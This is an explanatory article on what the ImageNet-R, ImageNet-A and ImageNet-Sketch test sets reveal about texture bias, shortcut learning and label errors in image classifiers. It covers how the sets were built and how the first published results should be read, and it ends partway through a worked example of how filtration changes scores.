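# What ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch reveal about texture bias and spurious correlations in image classifiers

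## Why a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "acoustic guitar". For more than a decade, researchers have trained and compared classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and good ones correctly label most new photographs of the same kind. They can do much worse on drawings, paintings and toys, and on certain difficult photographs, even where people still recognise the object. Three test sets from 2019 and 2020, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, measure that gap. A common explanation is that classifiers depend on surface texture and backgrounds more than on the object's shape. Low scores on the three sets are consistent with that explanation, but also with several others.

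### How a classifier learns and how researchers score it

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers set aside for testing. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues took the pictures from Flickr and other search engines and gave each one a single label (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

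During training, the network computes 1,000 scores for each photograph, one per class, and a formula turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss for that photograph, usually cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. It is close to 0 when the network puts nearly all its probability on that class, and large when it puts almost none there. An optimiser then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The procedure doesn't specify which property of the picture should raise the score for "cow", so the network can learn to use any property that lowers the loss.

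For the test, software resizes each picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, crops the central 224 by 224 pixels, and compares the network's highest-scored class with the label. The share of matches is the top-1 accuracy, and the error rate is 100% minus that. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports a top-1 accuracy of 76.13% for ResNet-50, the most common network in this literature. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

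ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). It slides small filters over the picture, each of which responds to a pattern in a small neighbourhood, and stacks many layers of them so that later layers combine information from wider areas. A vision transformer splits the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. CLIP is a training method, and the image network it trains can be either a CNN or a vision transformer. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet. They trained an image network and a text network together so that an image and its own text receive similar numerical codes, while mismatched pairs receive dissimilar ones. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the class name whose code is closest to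 the picture's. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled photographs.

A cue is any property of an image that helps to predict the class, such as outline, surface pattern, colour or background. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, such as fur or brickwork. By this definition, a picture crammed with bottles is a texture, even though a single bottle is a shape. Global shape is the overall outline and arrangement of an object, and local shape is the contours of its parts. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measures global and local shape separately. This is useful because a network's prediction could be unaffected by the position of an animal's head and still depend heavily on the contour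 of its ear.

### Cows on grass

Suppose a training set consists of 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels. The cows stand on grass in 95% of their photographs and on sand in the rest, and the proportions are reversed for the camels.

One possible rule uses only the ground: grass means cow, no grass means camel. It is right about 950 cows and 950 camels, which is 95%. Another rule uses only the animal's shape. Suppose it fails on one animal in twenty, because the animal is half hidden or too far away, and that these failures are unrelated to the ground. It also scores 95%. On 2,000 new photographs from the same source, the expected score for both rules is again 95%. On 100 photographs of cows on a beach, the ground rule scores 0% and the shape rule 95%.

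The two rules give different answers on about 190 of the 2,000 photographs in the ordinary test. Only the form rule is right on the 95 that show animals on the unusual ground, and only the ground rule is right on the 95 that show hidden or distant animals on the usual ground. The rules therefore make the same number of mistakes, so both have an accuracy of 95%. A test set of two million photographs would only measure that accuracy more precisely. Sorting the test photographs by background would immediately reveal the ground rule, but someone would first have to suspect that the background mattered.

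Real networks can use both cues at once. A network that weighed them as well as possible would still have a top-1 accuracy of 95%, because the cues are equally reliable and it could only guess when they conflict. But its cross-entropy loss would fall from about 0.20 to about 0.08, because it could be far more confident when they agree. Training therefore pushes the network to use the grass as well as the cow, even when this doesn't improve accuracy. On the beach, this network would be right a little less than half the time.

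In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. It returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in an Alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for a cow on a beach. That evidence is anecdotal, but their main experiment tested the effect of location with automatic wildlife cameras, which stay in one place, so the background hardly changes between pictures. A classifier had a 19.06% error rate on new pictures from the cameras it had trained on and 41.04% on pictures of the same kinds of animal from other cameras in the same region. When they cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error still more than doubled at new locations, so background seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between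 sites.

### Shortcut learning

The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not part of what makes an animal a cow. The beach photographs are an example of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model is trained on and the images it is tested on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) connects the two ideas by narrowing down all the decision rules a network could implement. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also work on new data drawn in the same way. A smaller group also works on shifted data, in the way people intended. A shortcut is a rule that works on new data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on shifted data.

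"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" demonstrates this with a toy task. A small network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned location, and when the experimenters moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance. Nothing in the training pictures indicated which of the three solutions was intended, and the paper concedes that the intended solution depends on the observer.

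Texture is not spurious in the way that background grass is, because it belongs to the object, as an elephant's skin does. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a different problem, in which a network may treat one real attribute as the object's whole definition and ignore the others. Texture bias and reliance on backgrounds can therefore both be shortcuts, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

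"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" says that a good out-of-distribution test should have data that clearly differ from the training data, a well-defined right answer, and a task that current models struggle with. The last condition is a sensible way to focus limited research time, but tests chosen because models fail them will make models look bad, whatever the reason for the failures.

### The test sets and five explanations for a low score

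*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 black-and-white sketch-like images, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, all of which ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, such as paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and sculptures.

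On ordinary photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes, ResNet-50 has an error rate of 7.9%. On ImageNet-R it has 63.9%. At least five things can produce a drop like that one:

- (a) A cue that the model relied on is gone.
- (b) The image statistics are unfamiliar, so that the model copes badly whatever cues remain.
- (c) Someone chose the images because a model fails on them.
- (d) The object is small, off-centre or one of several.
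- (e) The label is wrong.

Only the missing cue bears directly on texture bias, and its effect is very hard to separate from that of unfamiliar image statistics. A pencil sketch of a cat lacks the texture of fur, but it also looks like almost nothing in ImageNet, whose annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." When Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues found that their CNNs did badly on silhouettes and edge drawings, they identified the unfamiliar statistics as a confound, so they then used images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

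Another option is to start from ordinary photographs and suppress a single cue. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away much of the texture, but only 28% after they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys local shape. This comes closer to isolating a cue, but shuffling also adds straight seams that photographs don't contain. Training-data experiments instead hold the network and the training recipe fixed, add or withhold drawings, and measure how much of the drop in accuracy disappears. If most of it disappears, unfamiliarity with drawings is the likely cause, though the drawings may also have taught the network to use shape.

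Comparisons across many published models are weaker for this purpose because the models tend to differ in size, data and training recipe together. Test images can also differ in several ways at once. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues criticize earlier robustness sets for varying time, camera and location together, and they built a companion set of shopfront pictures from Google StreetView in which only the country, only the year or only the camera changes. ImageNet-R has no such control, so a plush toy differs from a photographed animal in texture, proportions and setting all at once.

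A model can score very badly on images selected because it misclassified them, even if its mistakes are random. Suppose a model gets a random 10% of photographs wrong, and only those photographs are collected. It scores 0% on the collection, while a second model with equally random but unrelated mistakes scores 90%. Testing models that weren't used in the selection can therefore show whether chance explains the low score. DenseNet-121, another CNN, scores around 2% on ImageNet-A, so chance doesn't explain it there. DenseNet-121 shares a weakness with the network used to select the images, but that weakness could come from texture, background, framing or something else. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues suggest colour, texture and background as causes, but they base this on viewing tens of thousands of candidate images, not on an experiment that changed one of these factors.

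Framing is easier to test, because an experimenter can enlarge or move the crop and leave the rest alone. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% by enlarging each picture and cropping its centre. They also found that the position of the crop mattered a lot on ImageNet-A but little on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Some of ImageNet-A's difficulty therefore comes from the object's position and size. How much is less certain than the gain in accuracy suggests, because a tighter crop also removes background that may have misled the network.

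To find wrong labels, Volkov and colleagues re-examined the ImageNet validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class. For ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, they took the images on which two strong models agree, counted how often the label disagrees with both, and subtracted the rate at which the same two models are jointly wrong on ImageNet. They estimated that at least roughly 6% of labels are wrong in ImageNet-A, 1.5% in ImageNet-R and 6% in ImageNet-Sketch. These figures are minimums only if the two models are no more likely to share mistakes on sketches and odd photographs than on ordinary ones, which is a generous assumption. Even so, errors on this scale explain very little of a 56-point gap on ImageNet-R. They matter more as models improve. If a classifier gets 90% of ImageNet-A images right,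 a 6% rate of wrong labels could account for more than half of its remaining errors.

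## What sketches and artistic renditions show

A pencil drawing of a goldfish keeps the outline of the fish but has no orange scales and usually no water. If classifiers depend on surface texture, drawings should be hard for them, and results on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R show that they are. But choices made in collecting the two datasets also affect the scores.

### Sketches for 1,000 classes

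The earlier sketch collections that Wang and colleagues cite have 7, 125 and 345 classes, far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000. To test classifiers trained on ImageNet, they wanted drawings for every class, about as many in total as there are validation photographs. For each class they searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus the class name, accepted only black-and-white results, and collected 100 images. They then deleted by hand any images that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. Where fewer than the target of 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies.

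A flipped copy adds little information, because a network that recognises a sketch of a tricycle will usually recognise its mirror image. If a class has 25 distinct sketches and 25 mirrored copies, and a network gets about half of them right, the standard error of its accuracy on that class is about 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 distinct sketches. The larger error hardly matters for an average over 1,000 classes, but it makes comparisons between single classes less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues describe 50,000 images, while TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 50,889 in the released version.

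Wang and colleagues first tested AlexNet, a CNN from 2012 that classifies a little under 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 12.0%, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, so the network does extract some information from drawings. The correct class was among its five highest-scored classes for about a quarter of the sketches.

### Penalising predictions from small patches

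ImageNet-Sketch appeared together with a training method, patch-wise adversarial regularization, which Wang and colleagues wanted to test at a realistic scale. The first layer of a CNN responds only to small patches of the picture. If single patches already help to predict the class, the later layers can add up these local hints and never have to learn how the parts of the object fit together. The method tries to prevent this by making single patches useless for prediction. It works as follows:

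1. The first layer turns a photograph into a grid of positions, with a short list of numbers at each position. Each list depends only on the patch underneath it, which in AlexNet is 11 by 11 pixels.
2. A small extra classifier, the side classifier, receives one of these lists and predicts the class of the whole photograph from it. The same side classifier, with the same weights, runs at every position.
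3. The optimiser adjusts the side classifier so that its predictions get better.
4. At the same time, the optimiser adjusts the first layer so that the side classifier's predictions get worse. It does this by reversing the sign of the gradient (the signal for how to change each weight) where it passes from the side classifier into the first layer.
5. The complete network must still predict the right class at its final layer.

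The main network therefore minimises its ordinary loss minus λ times the side classifier's average loss over all positions, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The side classifier minimises its own loss. If a patch contains no information about the class, and all 1,000 classes are equally common, the side classifier's best option is to give each class a probability of 0.1%, for a cross-entropy loss of about 6.9. If a patch of a goldfish's orange scales lets it give "goldfish" a probability of 5%, its loss on that patch falls to about 3.0. The main network can then lower its own loss by changing the first layer so that the scales no longer help predict the class.

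Wang and colleagues took an AlexNet that had finished ordinary training and trained it with the penalty for five more passes through the ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.04% to 13.06%. Variants with a more powerful side classifier, larger patches, or a penalty on the second layer reached only 12.66% to 12.87%.

The one-point gain is small, but it is unlikely to be due to the choice of sketches. Both networks got 5,025 sketches right. The original AlexNet got another 1,098 right that the retrained one missed, and the retrained one got 1,617 right that the original missed. If the two were equally good, the 2,715 sketches that only one of them got right should split roughly evenly, give or take about 26. The actual split is 260 away from even, which is too far for chance, even allowing for some mirrored copies. It is less certain that the penalty caused the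 whole gain, because Wang and colleagues report no AlexNet that had five extra passes without it. Retraining also changed which sketches the network recognised much more than how many. The retrained network missed 18% of the sketches the original got right.

Some of the corrected mistakes fit the idea that AlexNet relies on local patterns. It had called an Afghan hound a mop, a stethoscope a hook and a tricycle a safety pin. Only the hound looks like a texture mistake. Mistaking a stethoscope's curved tube for a hook is a confusion about local shape, which a network could make without using texture. The retrained network also made new mistakes, such as calling three keyboards, two of them with missing keys, crossword puzzles. Wang and colleagues picked these examples after the fact, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

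Colour may account for part of the gain. A patch of 11 by 11 pixels can show colour and very fine patterns, but not the coarser patterns of a giraffe's coat in close-up. Wang and colleagues also tested the penalty on PACS, a smaller benchmark with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. The penalty raised AlexNet's accuracy on sketches from 54.0% to 62.6%, on paintings and cartoons by about 4 points, and on photographs only from 87.7% to 88.6%. They point out that sketches are the only colourless style of the four, so a network that had learned to use colour would be at a particular disadvantage there.

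A blunter method can produce larger gains. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, passed training images through a filter with new random weights each time. This preserves shapes larger than the filter but changes colours and fine patterns unpredictably. An added loss term penalised the network for giving different answers to differently filtered versions of the same image. AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 10.28% to 18.09%. Stylized training, which repaints the training images in the style of random artworks, reached 17.62% in the same comparison. The gain from random convolutions was 7.8 points, compared with 1.0 for Wang and colleagues' method. Gains are a fairer comparison than final scores here because Wang and colleagues started from a higher baseline of 12.04%.

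The improvement from training with random filters is decent evidence that ordinary training leaves AlexNet too dependent on colour and local pattern to do well on drawings. But Xu and colleagues count colour as part of texture, so their result can't separate the effect of colour from that of local pattern. Random filters also expose the network to strange-looking images during training, which could improve its accuracy on sketches even if texture had never been the problem. Even with this training, AlexNet misclassified more than 80% of the sketches.

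### How ImageNet-R differs

For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with style words, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Other style words included "origami", "embroidery", "graffiti", "tattoo", "plush object" and "video game". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, selected the results that were renditions of the class. Graduate students then filtered the images again to make sure that each label was correct and that no image fit more than one. The resulting 30,000 images are of a kind that ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude.

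ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Renditions of some objects are rare (strawberries are easier to find than radiators), and some pairs of classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, are almost impossible to tell apart in a drawing. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted any wrong answer to be an egregious mistake. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so a network that calls a sketched Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier is marked wrong. This difference alone means that a network's raw accuracies on the two sets aren't comparable.

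The two sets are also not independent, because Hendrycks and colleagues added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch to ImageNet-R. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings per class, so ImageNet-R's 200 classes could include at most about 10,000 of them, a third of ImageNet-R's images. ImageNet-R also includes things that ImageNet-Sketch lacks, such as toys and sculptures, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R. When a training method improves both scores, the second improvement is therefore weaker confirmation than an improvement on a separately collected set would be.

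### Duplicates and wrong labels

Hendrycks and colleagues reused the drawings but left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. Results on ImageNet-Sketch therefore include some images that Hendrycks and colleagues thought unfit for a test. Wrong labels scattered through the other classes are a bigger problem than the pirate ship class, which is one of 1,000 and can shift overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

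Most of the wrong labels are in ImageNet-Sketch, according to minimum estimates by Volkov and colleagues. Their two strong models agreed on 33,120 of its images, and their shared prediction differed from the label in 13.38% of these, compared with a joint error rate of 4.74% on ImageNet. The difference, 8.64% of 33,120, gives about 2,860 wrong labels, or roughly 6% of the set. For ImageNet-R, the same calculation uses 22,622 images and rates of 4.99% and 2.97%, and gives about 456. These totals exclude the images on which the two models disagree, about a third of ImageNet-Sketch and a quarter of ImageNet-R, which probably contain wrong labels too.

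The difference between the two sets is plausible. ImageNet-R went through two rounds of filtering and uses classes that are easy to tell apart, so it should have fewer wrong labels than ImageNet-Sketch, which went through one round of cleaning and covers all 1,000 classes.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with one annotator judging 34% of a sample of sketches to be mislabeled. But the sketches came from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark limited to images that a CLIP model got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. Because a model also counts as wrong when the label is wrong, this filter tends to select mislabeled images. When Guo applied the same rule to ImageNet's validation photographs, the share of wrong labels rose nearly fivefold, from 11.1% to 53.6%. If the rule had a similar effect on sketches, 34% in the sample would correspond to about 7% in ImageNet-Sketch as a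 whole. This estimate is very rough, because the strength of the effect varies between image sets, but it is close to Volkov and colleagues' minimum.

Label errors at this rate can't explain why AlexNet misclassifies 88% of sketches, but they could account for a difference of one or two percentage points between strong models if one model's predictions happen to match more of the wrong labels.

### The first results on ImageNet-R

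Hendrycks and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks trained in several ways and a larger network, ResNet-152. They compared each network's error rate on ImageNet-R with its error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The gap is the first rate minus the second.

| Network and training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
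| with pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| with speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| with stylized training | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-152, standard training | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same paper, distorts training images by passing them through other neural networks. They sent every training photograph separately through two networks, one that compresses and reconstructs pictures and one that sharpens them. As each photograph passed through, they damaged the network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero, flipping their signs or transposing them. The results were recognisable pictures with strange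 colours, smears and patterns. The ResNet-50 then trained on both distorted sets and the clean photographs. AugMix, an older method, applies random chains of simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of brightness levels.

Combining two data augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave the lowest ImageNet-R error of the methods compared. It lowered that error by 10.7 percentage points relative to standard training and raised error on ordinary photographs by only 0.1 points. Training on stylized images lowered ImageNet-R error by 5.4 points and raised error on ordinary photographs by 1.0 point.

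Adversarial training has the smallest gap but also the highest error on ImageNet-R. In this method, an algorithm changes each training image to raise the network's loss as much as possible, altering no pixel by more than 4/255 of the brightness range, and the network learns from the changed image. Compared with standard training, this raised the error on ordinary photographs by 17.2 points and the error on ImageNet-R by 4.7, so the gap shrank by 12.5 points even though the network became worse at both tasks. A program that guessed at random among the 200 classes would have an error rate of 99.5% on both sets and a gap of zero.

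Comparing ratios instead of differences doesn't solve this problem. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 39% of its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-R (36.1% out of 92.1%), and the adversarially trained one keeps 42% (31.4% out of 74.9%). The less accurate classifier still looks slightly more robust, so a gap is only informative when reported with both accuracies.

### Do the results point to texture?

Hendrycks and colleagues count ImageNet-R as support for the texture bias hypothesis. Renditions have different textures from photographs and standard networks do badly on them, while training that distorts textures recovers some of the accuracy. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the co-authors, goes further, concluding that texture bias "has the most support" of seven hypotheses about robustness. A caption in the thesis describes ImageNet-R as emphasising shape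 over texture.

The best evidence for this reading comes from a dataset where texture changes much less. On Hendrycks and colleagues' shopfront pictures, the standard network's error rate rose from 27.2% on North American shops to 56.7% on French ones. Stylized training and DeepAugment slightly increased the error on French shops (to 59.3% and 59.1%), and AugMix reduced it only to 55.4%. Methods that scramble texture therefore helped on renditions but made little difference when the country changed, as the texture hypothesis predicts. But the same pattern would appear if these methods merely accustomed networks to odd-looking images, because French shopfront pictures are ordinary photographs and practice with smeared colours shouldn't help with them.

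ResNet-152 has more layers than ResNet-50 and was trained without distorted images, yet its ImageNet-R error was 5.2 points lower, almost the same as the gain from stylized training. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign that larger networks are less biased towards texture, but they infer it from the error rates without measuring shape bias. The argument is circular because if every improvement on ImageNet-R counts as a reduction in texture bias, researchers can't use ImageNet-R to test whether texture bias caused the errors.

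Renditions also change far more than texture. The instructions for one task in *Vision-Flan* (2024), a collection of training tasks for models that handle both images and text, list 15 styles for ImageNet-R images, including toys, stickers, sculptures, graffiti and video games. A bronze sculpture of a lion keeps the animal's form but not its colour or fur. A cartoon lion may have the right colour and an enormous head. Origami replaces curved outlines with straight folds, a tattoo has skin for a background, and embroidery adds a conspicuous texture. Some of these changes affect shape, so a classifier that relied entirely on shape could also fail on them. A single error rate over all the styles combines these effects in proportions that depend on what people posted on Flickr.

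Familiarity with renditions may also reduce errors on ImageNet-R. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million labelled images in some 21,000 classes, lowered its ImageNet-R error by only 1.1 points. Pretraining a large ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram images lowered its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues note that renditions are common on Instagram, and that without examining the training images they can't tell whether ImageNet-R is a distribution shift for this network at all. The Instagram collection is also some 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Still, the 33-point drop is about three times what DeepAugment and AugMix achieved together, and it didn't require any method aimed at texture.

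ImageNet itself contains a small number of renditions, and Volkov and colleagues marked 410 among the validation images that have a single correct class. Four strong classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels were 4 to 10 points less accurate on these than on all single-class images, with EfficientNetV2 falling from 88.8% to 79.0%. Comparing these drops with ResNet-50's 56-point gap on ImageNet-R exaggerates the difference, because these networks are much stronger and the classes aren't the same. But these renditions also came from the same searches as the training images, which probably contain similar toys and models, so accuracy may depend less on whether an image is a rendition than on whether that kind of rendition is familiar.

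### Silhouettes and edge drawings

Geirhos and colleagues had run into the same difficulty two years earlier, in an experiment that controlled the images much better. They started with 160 colour pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 broad categories such as "bird", "car" and "bottle". All four of the CNNs they tested, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, classified every picture correctly. Any later failure therefore had to come from the changes they made to the pictures rather than from a difficult pose or a wrong label. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R have no matching photographs, so those other causes can't be ruled out in the same way.

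Geirhos and colleagues made three altered versions of each picture. The first was in greyscale. The second was a silhouette, made with software that filled the object with black. They checked each silhouette by hand, because a program can't determine whether an object should be solid, like a car wheel, or have a hole, like a doughnut. For the third, an edge detector blurred the picture slightly and then drew thin lines wherever the brightness changed abruptly. Between five and ten people classified each version, seeing each image for a fraction of a second, and the networks classified the same images.

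The networks and the people classified greyscale pictures about as accurately as the originals, so missing colour alone is unlikely to explain the failures on sketches, at least for broad categories. Colour could matter much more for telling bird species apart. The networks were far less accurate than the people on silhouettes. They fell even further behind on edge drawings, although these show not only the outline but also contours inside the object, such as the line of a wing or a car door. The networks evidently benefited less from these extra contours than the people did.

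One explanation is that the networks never learned to use shape well, because texture was enough for photographs. Another is that they could use the contours between surfaces in photographs, but not thin black lines on white, which hardly occur in their training data. This confound led Geirhos and colleagues to use images in which shape and texture conflict.

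## What natural adversarial examples show

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs, so unfamiliarity with pencil lines or brushstrokes is unlikely to explain low scores on it. But Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that two particular networks misclassified, which affects every later score. They called these photographs natural adversarial examples, by analogy with images that an attacker alters to fool a classifier.

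### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

The aim was a test without easy images, including those that a network can get right from a simple spurious cue. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet classes among which any confusion would be an egregious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They left out rare classes, classes whose appearance had changed since 2012 (such as "iPod"), common backdrops such as "valley", and classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". They then built the set as follows:

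1. They downloaded photographs of each class from sites including iNaturalist, where users upload and identify pictures of wildlife, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph: the four corners, the centre and the mirror image of each. Both networks had trained on ImageNet. One had then trained further on the 200 classes alone, and for the other they ignored the scores of the remaining 800 classes. If either network got any crop right, they deleted the photograph.
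3. They also deleted it if either network gave the true class a probability above 15%.
4. They kept at most 15 photographs of each type of confusion, because some, such as Persian cat and lynx, were heavily overrepresented.
5. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear, high-quality photographs of a single class by hand.

iNaturalist supplied 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Keeping only the photographs that the two networks misclassified left 8,925, and the cap on confusions reduced these to 1,452. The students picked 80 of those, about one in a thousand of the original photographs.

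With at most 15 photographs per confusion, the 1,452 dragonfly photographs must include at least 97 different wrong answers, so the networks' mistakes varied widely. But the cap also makes it impossible to see how common each mistake was, because a confusion that occurred 2,000 times would contribute the same 15 photographs to the shortlist as one that occurred 15 times. We therefore can't use the share of ImageNet-A errors that involve, say, a misleading background to estimate how often backgrounds mislead a classifier on ordinary photographs.

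Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The students kept photographs that were clear to a human eye and that two networks had failed on, so the gap between people and networks is wider than it would be on a random sample. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the students could have picked hundreds more such photographs of dragonflies if they had had the time.

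The same paper introduced ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images that tests whether classifiers can detect unfamiliar objects. They show things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but a ResNet-50 confidently assigned each image to one of those classes.

### What the mistakes look like

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through the candidate photographs and described several kinds of mistake. Some seem to come from backgrounds and nearby objects. The networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. The paper includes heatmaps for some of these pictures, highlighting the regions that contributed most to a class's score.

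Other mistakes seem to come from colour and texture, which the paper illustrates with dragonflies. In one demonstration, a network confidently classified a picture of something else as a banana, but classified it correctly after the colours were altered. Only the colours changed, so this is a real intervention, but it was done on a single picture.

Several examples don't fit a texture explanation well. The networks applied the label "tricycle" to bicycles and circles, and "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders, to thin radiating lines. These look like shape mistakes, in which the network identifies a whole object from one part or contour. The errors on a swimming alligator were even harder to explain, because the prediction changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel in different frames.

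Hendrycks and colleagues didn't count how often each kind of mistake occurs. Heatmaps alone also can't establish what caused a mistake. If a network labels an object "nail" and the heatmap highlights the wood behind it, the wood probably raised the score for "nail", but the network might still have misclassified the object against a plain background. Testing this requires changing the picture, for example by replacing the background, and running the network again.

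### The first results

Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues found the following accuracies on ImageNet-A.

| Network and training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| with stylized training | 2.30% |
| with AugMix | 3.8% |
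| with Mixup | 6.6% |
| with CutMix | 7.3% |
| with pretraining on Places365 | 1.56% |
| with pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNet-50 with Res2Net blocks | 14.59% |
| ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Mixup blends two training photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Res2Net blocks change the architecture so that a single layer can process patterns at several scales. DeiT is a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with heavy data augmentation.

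Stylized training raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points, although it had lowered the error rate on ImageNet-R by 5.4 points. If reliance on texture were the main reason for failure on ImageNet-A, a method designed to reduce it should have helped more. The result doesn't rule out texture as a cause, since a photograph can be difficult in several ways and fixing one of them may not be enough.

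The Places365 result suggests the same conclusion. Networks trained on that collection of scenes reportedly develop more object detectors and fewer texture detectors. Yet a ResNet-50 pretrained on Places365 and then trained on ImageNet did slightly worse than one trained on ImageNet alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy stayed below 2%. This isn't strong evidence against a single widespread shortcut, which might have been easier to unlearn, because the fine-tuning used only about 30 photographs per class.

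They concluded that better architectures are a more promising route to robustness than data augmentation or ten times more labelled data. But the comparison in the table does not isolate the effect of architecture, because DeiT's training included Mixup, which had raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 4 points, as they acknowledge. Training alone can also make a large difference. Taesiri and colleagues tested two published versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture, and the one with newer, more heavily augmented training scored 16.62%, against 0.21% for the older one.

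### How filtration changes the scores

Suppose models A and B each misclassify 200 of the same 1,000 photographs, so both have an accuracy of 80%. Someone builds a hard test set from the 200 photographs that A got wrong. A scores 0% on it by construction. If B also misclassified 120 of them, it gets the other 80 right and scores 40%. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B misclassifies a fifth of the 200, as it does in the full set, and scores 80%.

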